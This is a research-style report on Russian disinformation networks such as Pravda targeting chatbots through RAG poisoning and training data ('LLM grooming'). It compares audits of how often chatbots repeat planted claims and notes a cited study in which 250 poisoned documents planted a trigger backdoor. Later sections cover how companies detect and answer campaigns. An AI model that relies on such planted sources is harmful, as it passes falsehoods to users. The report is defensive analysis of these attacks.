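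A live search works much faster. The chatbot looks up the user's question and bases its answer on a few of the results. A page published in the morning can affect an answer that afternoon. The answer often includes a link, so researchers can trace the source and the chatbot's owner can block the site. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and they call planting pages for it "RAG poisoning".

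Most of the audits tested chatbots that search the web, so they are mainly evidence about live search. The best-known audit, by NewsGuard, does not separate the two routes.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of Russian websites that copy pro-Kremlin material and translate it automatically. Viginum, the French government service that counters foreign information operations, exposed it in February 2024 as part of a larger network called Portal Kombat. Forensic analysis linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea, according to *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) by DFRLab, the digital forensics lab of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

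The fullest description of the network is in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) by the American Sunlight Project, a US research group that counted 97 distinct sites at 182 web addresses. Most target a country, but some target a language, an organisation such as NATO or a politician such as Emmanuel Macron. The sites repost articles from RT, the news agency TASS and pro-Russian Telegram channels, and publish nothing original.

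Hardly anyone reads the network's sites. The site for the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. It published 3,474 articles in two days the next month. The network's typical Telegram channel had eight subscribers.

The figure of 3.6 million articles a year, which Morales cites from the Across study, is an estimate by the American Sunlight Project. Its researchers picked ten of the 97 sites at random and counted what each published in 48 hours in January or early February 2025. The sites averaged 213.4 articles each. Multiplying that by 97 sites and the 182.5 two-day periods in a year gives about 3.8 million. The published figure is a little lower, apparently because the researchers multiplied by 95 sites.

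The estimate of 3.6 million articles a year comes from a small sample of ten sites. The Serbian-language site alone published 1,112 of the 2,134 articles in the sample, and without it the same calculation gives about 2 million a year. But the sample left out the American site, which published more than all ten together, so the researchers think their estimate is too low. PULSE-Z cites a separate count of about 6,000 articles a day in 2024 (2.2 million a year) and up to 23,000 a day in May 2025 (8.4 million a year). The 3.6 million is therefore the right order of magnitude, but many of these articles are copies or translations of the same text.

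### Did its operators build it for machines?

The American Sunlight Project inferred the network's purpose from its design. The sites have no search function, scrolling often fails, and pictures overlap the text. Nothing suggests that the operators are trying to win more readers, yet they publish constantly and optimise the pages for search engines. The researchers concluded that the pages were most likely meant for software that collects text from the web, and named the technique LLM grooming.

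They also suggested two other motives. The operators may want to saturate the internet so that people, or the sites people read, come across the material by chance. Or they may want readers to see the same claim in several places, since repetition makes it more believable. The work may also be done by contractors who are paid by volume and have little reason to care whether anyone reads it.

The timing evidence for grooming is weak. The American Sunlight Project says the network appeared in February 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. But a footnote in its report puts the founding in early 2022, and Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) gives April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT. If either earlier date is right, the operators can't have built the first sites in response to ChatGPT, though they could have found a new use for them later.

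Later accounts express more certainty than this evidence supports. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, wrote that NewsGuard had "confirmed" Pravda's purpose. They quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that the idea was familiar in Moscow, but not that Pravda's operators had adopted it. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, also presents grooming as an established fact in the foreword to the EEAS report of March 2026.

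The best evidence of intent concerns a different organisation, the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under American, British and EU sanctions. Bloomberg obtained 73 of its internal documents from 2023 to 2026. They describe plans for websites to attract search traffic and influence chatbots with false information about politicians, according to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation. The agency planned about 200,000 web pages for one project in Germany and an imitation of Wikipedia for Armenia. It launched at least three such sites before the hosting company blocked them.

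Some operators treat AI models as a target. But "shifting" is probably too strong a word, because the documents include proposals, which may promise more than the agency could deliver, and they describe chatbots as a target in addition to human readers.

### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

In a March 2025 audit, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, about false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and were inconclusive in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. NewsGuard's testers pose as ordinary users, such as a voter or a worried parent, according to an article in Lawfare.

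A much lower figure came from Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. On 22 April 2025 they asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 13 questions in English. They used four instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers. For each question, they requested a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four answers cited a Pravda site to support a false claim.

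Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard, including whether Volodymyr Zelensky had spent military aid on a retreat that Hitler used to visit. Even if all 21 false answers had been to those five questions, the rate for them would have been 13% (21 of 160), less than half of NewsGuard's, so the choice of questions cannot explain the whole difference. NewsGuard also tested more chatbots, and a tester who plays a role may get more false answers than one who asks a plain question. Asking for sources may also make false answers less likely.

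Scoring could explain some of the rest. In a similar NewsGuard audit in 2024, 152 of 570 answers repeated a false claim outright and 29 did so with a disclaimer, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*. NewsGuard's published rate of 31.75% includes both groups, and would have been 26.7% without the answers that had disclaimers. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of failing to separate claims that a chatbot repeated from claims it flagged as disinformation, and of not publishing its full questions or coding rules for the 2025 audit.

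The 2024 audit covered a different Russian operation, Storm-1516, but the rate was almost the same as for Pravda a year later. This suggests that the 33% reflects how chatbots handle obscure Russian falsehoods in general more than the success of one network. Pravda also copies everything it publishes from other sources, so a chatbot that repeats one of its claims may have found it on RT.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute their results to data voids, subjects that reliable sources barely cover. None of the 96 answers to broad questions, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, cited Pravda. Chatbots cited it in 14 of 160 answers (9%) to NewsGuard's questions and in 20 of 160 answers (13%) to narrow questions that matched Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda links would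 have appeared in answers to every kind of question.

This argument is stronger against the idea that Pravda has infected chatbots generally than against grooming itself. An attacker could look for data voids and fill them. The researchers doubt that Pravda does this, because it copies stories whether or not other media cover them, but the user gets the same false answer whatever the operators intend. The sample is also small, as the researchers acknowledge, and one chatbot can dominate the results. Gemini gave about two thirds of the answers that supported a false claim, while nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot.

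### The audits of 2026

Newer audits cover more answers and newer models, but their results still differ. The British think tank Demos took 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin (Euronews, 2026). Of 3,000 answers from five models, 16.6% supported or amplified the claims (Miller, *AI Manipulation*). Another 31% used the claims without mentioning their source, and 52% rebutted them (InternetUA, *Дослідження*, 2026).

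The Global Disinformation Index's brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports the highest rate. Its questions covered only subjects that pro-Kremlin sites promote and mainstream media ignore. The largest audit is *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), which Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies wrote for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga. It examined what AI assistants told users about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election.

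| Audit | Questions about | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False claims that Pravda had spread | 10 chatbots | 33% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | A mix of broad and narrow claims | 416 answers, 4 chatbots | 5% supported the claim |
| Miller, for Demos | Claims by a Russian front group | 3,000 answers, 5 models | 17% supported the claim |
| GDI | Known data voids | 256 answers, 2 models | About 70% repeated the claim |
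| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | An election | 18,263 answers, 4 assistants | 4% to 35% cited hostile-state sources, depending on the language |

The choice of questions alone can produce very different rates from the same chatbot. If v is the share of questions that fall into a data void, then:

overall rate = v × rate in data voids + (1 − v) × rate elsewhere

If a chatbot repeats false claims in 70% of its answers on data voids and 1% of its other answers, an audit made up entirely of data voids will find a rate of 70%, and one that is half data voids will find 35.5%. Both figures are correct, but in ordinary use, if one question in a thousand is about a data void, a user will get a false claim about 1.1% of the time.

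Chatbots that repeat a claim do not always present it as true. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested claims in 70% of its answers and Mistral Large in 71%. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of those answers and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of Mistral's. When GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened, Claude attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers to the same question ranged from a flat yes to a statement that there was no evidence, so checking a chatbot's answer only once can easily give the wrong impression.

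The Latvian audit doesn't fit the data void explanation, because assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states most often when the subject was well documented. They cited such sources in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. However, the answers were generally factual, and an answer can cite a Russian ministry without repeating a falsehood. An assistant that searches in Russian will naturally find more Russian sources, so the language of the question explains many of the citations, though data voids may still explain many of the false answers.

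Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also found that Pravda supplied only 1% of the hostile citations. Most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) had earlier run a test in five languages. Almost a fifth of answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state, and questions with a pro-Russian slant drew more of these citations. Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots give users access to content from RT and Sputnik despite EU sanctions, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). Established, well-known outlets seem to appear in chatbots' answers far more often than a covert network with millions of pages.

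Better coverage does not always stop chatbots from giving misinformation. The charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about false claims and fake images, and some gave misinformation both before and after it had published articles on those claims and images.

Few of these audits test whether planted pages cause false answers. GDI came closest, by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for only one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13 of 34. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the claims may have reached Claude through other sites, in which case the planted pages were not essential.

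### What has reached the training data

Evidence about training data is much more limited. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 Pravda articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 English-language ones a year later. That is still a tiny share, since each monthly release contains about two billion items.

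To find out whether a model had absorbed such material, the researchers gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the first sentence of an article and let it continue. The model reproduced an RT article about American "biolabs" in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But being archived is not enough for a text to be absorbed. The archive also held nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to the Doppelganger campaign, and the model reproduced nothing from them. The researchers couldn't test Pravda this way because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed.

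DFRLab thinks the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models. It cites an experiment in which as few as 250 malicious documents taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. That is much easier than changing what a model says about a subject that thousands of other pages also cover. A better reason for concern is that Pravda's material can reach models through other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Pravda links among Wikipedia's sources, and a developer who filters out Pravda's own sites will still want to train on Wikipedia.

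### What this means for a company

A little-known company is close to a data void. If a chatbot picked its sources at random from all the pages about a company, 20 planted pages would supply 1% of the sources for a company with 2,000 reliable pages and 80% for a company with five. Real search engines rank pages by quality, which should help the first company more than the second, because the second has few good pages to promote.

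Large companies have data voids too. Many reliable pages describe what an energy group does, but there may be none on whether a particular valve failed at a particular plant. Breaking news can also create a brief void. In the 44 minutes before Vinci posted its written denial of the 2016 hoax, a chatbot that searched the web would have found the false headlines and some agency reports of the denial, but nothing on the company's site.

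False claims about companies may also be harder for a chatbot to recognise. Carl Miller, a co-author of the Demos report, described the claims it tested as "lurid". A chatbot may reject lurid claims because they sound absurd, but a false report that a supplier is late in paying its debts sounds ordinary.

None of the audits above set out to measure how often chatbots repeat planted claims about companies or products, so all this is inference. NewsGuard did ask whether Zelensky had banned the social network Truth Social, but that claim was about Zelensky rather than the company. A direct test would compare companies that have many reliable pages about them with companies that have few. It would ask chatbots the same neutral questions about each company several times and trace the source of every false answer.

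The closest thing to direct evidence comes from a DFRLab test of Llama. When given a company's name, the model reliably reproduced the phone number and web address from a press release that someone had paid to distribute. The details were harmless, and this is a single example from an old model. But it shows that paid text about a company can pass a large developer's filters and stay in the model, and a false press release could do the same.

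Paying for a press release is also ordinary marketing. Companies have tried to rank higher in search results since the 1990s, and many now do the same for chatbots, a practice called generative engine optimisation. Miller counts more than 50 firms that sell it and puts the market at $1.01 billion in 2025. The techniques overlap almost completely with those of a hostile campaign, since both involve publishing pages that a chatbot is likely to find, understand and cite.

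The American Sunlight Project uses malign intent as the test for manipulation, but deception is easier to check. A manufacturer that publishes accurate test results under its own name is marketing, even if it writes the page entirely for chatbots. If it sets up ten "independent" review sites that recommend its products, it is manipulating information, even though it attacks nobody. A competitor that uses such sites to invent a safety defect is also manipulating information, and does more harm. In all three cases, the chatbot may present the claims in the same neutral tone.

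## What can a targeted company do, and does it help?

Once many people have seen a false claim, a company will usually do better to answer it than to stay silent. In the most relevant experiment, a 30-second attack video cut people's liking for an organisation by 23 points out of 100 when the organisation did not respond, and by 1 to 10 points when it had warned them beforehand. Answering afterwards worked about as well. But the target was a charity, and the experiment did not measure how long the protection lasted. EU rules can help against fraud and fake accounts, although states and platforms control most of the tools. The company also has to work out whether it faces a campaign or real public anger, and bot-detection software can easily lead it to the wrong conclusion.

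### How analysts recognise a campaign

Analysts look mainly at how accounts behave together, because they can rarely tell from a single post who is behind it. In Overload, the Russia-aligned operation that ENISA calls Matryoshka, "seeder" accounts publish the videos and "amplifier" accounts reshare them, according to the EEAS. Spamouflage, a Chinese-aligned network, sometimes uses three groups of accounts: some pose as dissidents and post a false allegation, others post it in replies to government bodies, and the rest share a screenshot of it and call for action against the supposed author. An attacker could do the same to a company by posting an allegation as a fake employee, repeating it in replies to a regulator's account, and demanding that the chief executive resign.

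Real customers also share the same posts, so an analyst has to know how much overlap to expect by chance. If two people each share 20 of 1,000 posts about a company, picked at random, they will have 0.4 posts in common on average (20 × 20 / 1,000). Fifteen in common would be far too many for chance, but could still have an innocent explanation, such as both people belonging to the same trade union.

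The evidence is stronger when the same accounts also act together on unrelated subjects. The EEAS maps which channels appear in the same incidents, and it found one network of fake X accounts that amplified both Spamouflage and Overload. Disappointed restaurant customers would have no obvious reason to amplify both. Other people usually join in when anger is real, but the EEAS found no sign that accounts outside the known networks were systematically spreading either operation's posts.

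A campaign and real anger can also occur together, as they did at Lynas, where fake accounts joined a real environmental group. Proof of coordination therefore doesn't show that the complaint is false or that nobody else shares it.

### Why most flagged accounts can be real

Suppose 10,000 accounts criticise a company and 5% of them are fake. A detector catches 90% of the fake accounts but wrongly flags 10% of the real ones. It will flag 450 of the 500 fake accounts and 950 of the 9,500 real ones, so only 32% of the 1,400 flagged accounts are fake.

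A company that dismissed all the flagged accounts as bots would be ignoring about two real critics for every fake one. It would also exaggerate the problem if it announced that 14% of its critics were bots, since the true share is 5%. Anyone who knows the detector's error rates can correct for this:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In this example, the true share is (14% − 10%) / (90% − 10%) = 5%. If Cyabra's software had these invented error rates, its figure of 21% fake profiles in the Cracker Barrel dispute would correspond to a true share of about 14%. A company that buys such a service should therefore ask for the software's false alarm rate before quoting the results.

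A second check helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. If another test with the same error rates is run on the 1,400 flagged accounts, it will flag 405 fake ones and 95 real ones, so 81% of the accounts flagged by both tests will be fake. Two programs that both treat repeated slogans as suspicious would help much less, because they would wrongly flag many of the same people.

For most business decisions, the company can set aside everything the detector flagged and ask whether the remaining complaints would lead to the same decision, without having to classify every account. In the example, 8,600 accounts remain and only 50 of them are fake. If most of those accounts object to a new logo, the bots make little difference to the company's conclusion about whether customers like it.

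### Does answering work?

Companies often ignore a rumour, demand its removal or publish the facts. Etter, Haack and colleagues (2025), in *How to Counter Fake News*, argue that all three fall short, because people adjust their views to what they think others believe, even when they know a story is false. One of their cases is the furniture retailer Wayfair, which faced baseless accusations of child trafficking in 2020. Its clarifications did not stop the rumours, which eventually reached some 4.5 million people, according to an excerpt published under the same title.

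Denials did not stop the rumours in these cases, but they may have limited their spread. Nobody knows how far the rumours would have gone otherwise. Vinci's denial seems to have worked within minutes. Investors had a strong reason to look for a correction because they had money at stake, unlike people sharing a shocking story about a furniture shop.

Boman (2021), in *Examining characteristics of prebunking strategies to overcome PR disinformation attacks*, made the missing comparison with an experiment on astroturfing, in which an organisation disguises its own campaign as a grassroots movement. The target was the Humane Society of the United States, an animal charity, and the attacker was Humane Watch, a front group that had long campaigned against it. The 965 participants rated the charity from 0 to 100, watched a Humane Watch video, and rated the charity again. Some read a message from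 the charity before the video, some read one afterwards, and 121 saw only the video.

Among people who saw only the video, the charity's rating fell by 23.2 points on average. A basic advance warning reduced the fall to 10.4 points, and the most effective warning reduced it to 1.3 points. That warning explained what astroturfing is and who funded the attacker, in language that left readers free to make up their own minds.

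An organisation that doesn't know who is attacking it can still use part of this approach. The version that stressed the reader's freedom but left out details about the attacker limited the fall to 4.9 points, compared with 7.9 for the version that gave those details but didn't mention the reader's freedom.

The change in liking did not differ significantly between people who read the charity's message before the video and those who read it afterwards. Reading it first led to slightly higher reputation scores, at 4.77 against 4.61 on a seven-point scale, and made people a little less willing to spread the video. A company that misses the chance to warn people therefore still has good reason to reply.

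A company would probably achieve less than the experiment suggests. Participants had to see the charity's message, while most customers never read a corporate statement. Participants also already liked the charity, rating it about 77 points on average, and people might give a mining or oil company less benefit of the doubt. *Protecting Against Disinformation* (Boman, 2023) describes a further experiment with 534 people, in which an advance warning again worked better than no response.

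Silence may still be right when hardly anyone has seen the claim, because a reply introduces it to new people. Everyone in the 2021 experiment saw the attack, so the results can't show when silence is better. Suppose, for illustration, that a reply saves 17 points of liking among people who have seen the attack, roughly the average gain from the four advance warnings, and loses one point among everyone else. Replying to the whole audience then does more good than harm once about 6% of it has seen the attack. The real loss may be smaller. Boman's 2023 article cites a study by Wigley and Pfau in which a warning slightly improved an organisation's image even when no crisis followed.

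### How long does a warning last?

The best result on duration comes from an Instagram study, *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (2026), in which researchers showed 375,597 British users a 19-second video about emotional manipulation as an advertisement. People who had seen it were 21 percentage points better than a control group at spotting manipulation in a headline, and the effect lasted five months. But only 806 people took the quiz that measured this, and they may have been unusually attentive. Being able to spot a manipulative headline also doesn't mean someone will keep trusting a company after an attack.

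Other results are less encouraging. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*, a summary of five American studies, reports modest protection that fades fairly quickly without reminders. In one of those studies, up to 60% of participants had dropped out by day 30, which makes the rate of fading hard to estimate. *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources* (Chun, Durbin and colleagues, 2024) found that a warning made people less likely to choose unreliable news but did not neutralise the misinformation itself.

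A warning's limited reach may be an even bigger problem than its fading. If the charity's best warning had reached only 10% of its audience, the average fall in liking would have been 21 points (0.1 × 1.3 + 0.9 × 23.2), only slightly less than the 23.2 points with no warning. A company can email its staff and large investors before a likely attack, but it can't easily reach everyone who might see a viral video.

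### Should someone else make the correction?

A company usually knows the facts best, but it has an obvious interest in the outcome. *Simulating Strategies for Defense Against Brand-Targeted Online Disinformation* (Boots, 2026) uses a computer model to compare the company's own corrections with those from trusted third parties, such as journalists, regulators and independent experts. Each run simulates a false claim about a brand spreading through a network of 1,000 people.

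| Response | Highest share who believed the claim at one time | Share who ever believed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 82% |
| Advance warning to some people | 79% | 79% |
| Trusted third parties | 49% | 56% |
| Broad company rebuttal | 47% | 68% |
| Company correction once the claim has spread | 35% | 60% |
| Warning, third parties and a fast correction | 24% | 36% |

The company's late correction produced a lower peak than the third parties did, but about 38% of the people it corrected later believed the claim again, compared with 7% of those corrected by third parties. Combining the two kinds of correction did best on nearly every measure.

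These numbers describe the model and are not forecasts. Boots chose the settings without fitting them to real attacks, and ran each combination of conditions only five times. The model also assumes that third parties are more convincing to people who trust them, so their advantage is partly built in. A company correction issued only after the claim had spread gave a lower peak than a broad rebuttal that began as soon as the company detected the attack. This odd result suggests that the settings matter a great deal.

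Evidence from real people gives less support to the idea that the messenger matters. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) tested warning labels on false posts. Labels attributed to fact-checkers, an AI system, the platform or other users all reduced trust in the posts by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1, with no clear difference between them. But none of these sources was defending itself, so the study doesn't show whether people would discount a company's own denial. An experiment could test this directly by showing all participants the same correction, attributed to a company for half of them and to a regulator for the rest.

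### What EU rules cover

Most information manipulation is legal, so a company's options depend on the attacker's methods. According to the EEAS, the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, addresses failures by platforms that let illegal content or systemic risks spread. The act does not ban false stories as such. The European Commission and national regulators supervise the platforms and can impose large fines. The law does not apply to the people behind a campaign unless they run a regulated service.

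The systemic risks in the EEAS's outline of the DSA concern elections, civic participation and democratic debate, not harm to companies. A company would therefore do better to complain about illegal content, such as fraud or impersonation, or about behaviour that breaks a platform's rules, such as running a network of fake accounts.

| What the company can show | Who can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
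| Fraud, a forged document, blackmail or stolen data | Police and prosecutors | Seize servers, shut down websites, prosecute |
| Fake accounts or banned automation | The platform | Remove accounts, reduce their reach, cut off their income |
| A foreign operator or contractor behind the campaign | EU governments | Freeze assets, ban others from supplying services |
| Real people making a false but legal claim | None of the above | The company can reply |

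Financial regulators can also act when false news moves a share price or could have moved it, as the FCA did over Touchstone and the AMF did over Vinci. The AMF's fine against Bloomberg gives news agencies a reason to be more careful, but it doesn't compensate the investors who lost money.

### Can companies use the EU's Deterrence Playbook?

The EEAS published its FIMI Deterrence Playbook in March 2026. The playbook is meant to make campaigns more expensive by targeting the businesses and people that support them, instead of responding to each false post. It divides a campaign into the organisation that plans and pays for it, the digital infrastructure, and the content. It matches each part with sanctions, law enforcement, digital regulation or "resilience building", which includes public exposure and media literacy.

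Companies can't use these tools themselves, but they can prompt others to use some of them. A victim's complaint can start a police investigation, and a user's report can lead a platform to act. Sanctions are much harder to obtain, because investigators have to identify those responsible and all the EU governments have to agree. A smear by a domestic competitor would not normally qualify for sanctions, though the police and the platforms could still act against forgery or fake accounts.

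Companies are not the main users the EEAS has in mind. In its review of its work in 2025, EEAS (2026), it highlights cooperation with governments, NATO, journalists and civil society groups. It has also supported the FIMI-ISAC, a network through which civil society organisations coordinate their work against information manipulation. Companies appear in the playbook mostly as suppliers whose help the EU needs. For example, once the EU sanctions an operator, hosting and advertising firms may have to stop serving it.

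Companies could still benefit from action they didn't start, because attackers share suppliers. The X network that amplified both Spamouflage and Overload was for hire, so removing it would hurt both operations and perhaps a commercial client. In 2025, European police arrested seven people and dismantled a service behind 49 million fake accounts. Criminals had used such accounts to hide their identities, but could just as easily have used them to post false reviews.

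There is less evidence that this kind of pressure reduces the number of campaigns. The Social Design Agency is under EU sanctions, yet in 2025 its Doppelganger operation was about as active as before, or slightly less so. Its fake news site RRN changed its name but kept its web address. Doppelganger registered fewer imitation websites and seems to have abandoned its usual methods on Meta's platforms, so some of its work may have become harder. The EEAS reports how many people the EU has sanctioned and how many accounts platforms have removed, but it has no estimate of how many attacks these measures prevented.
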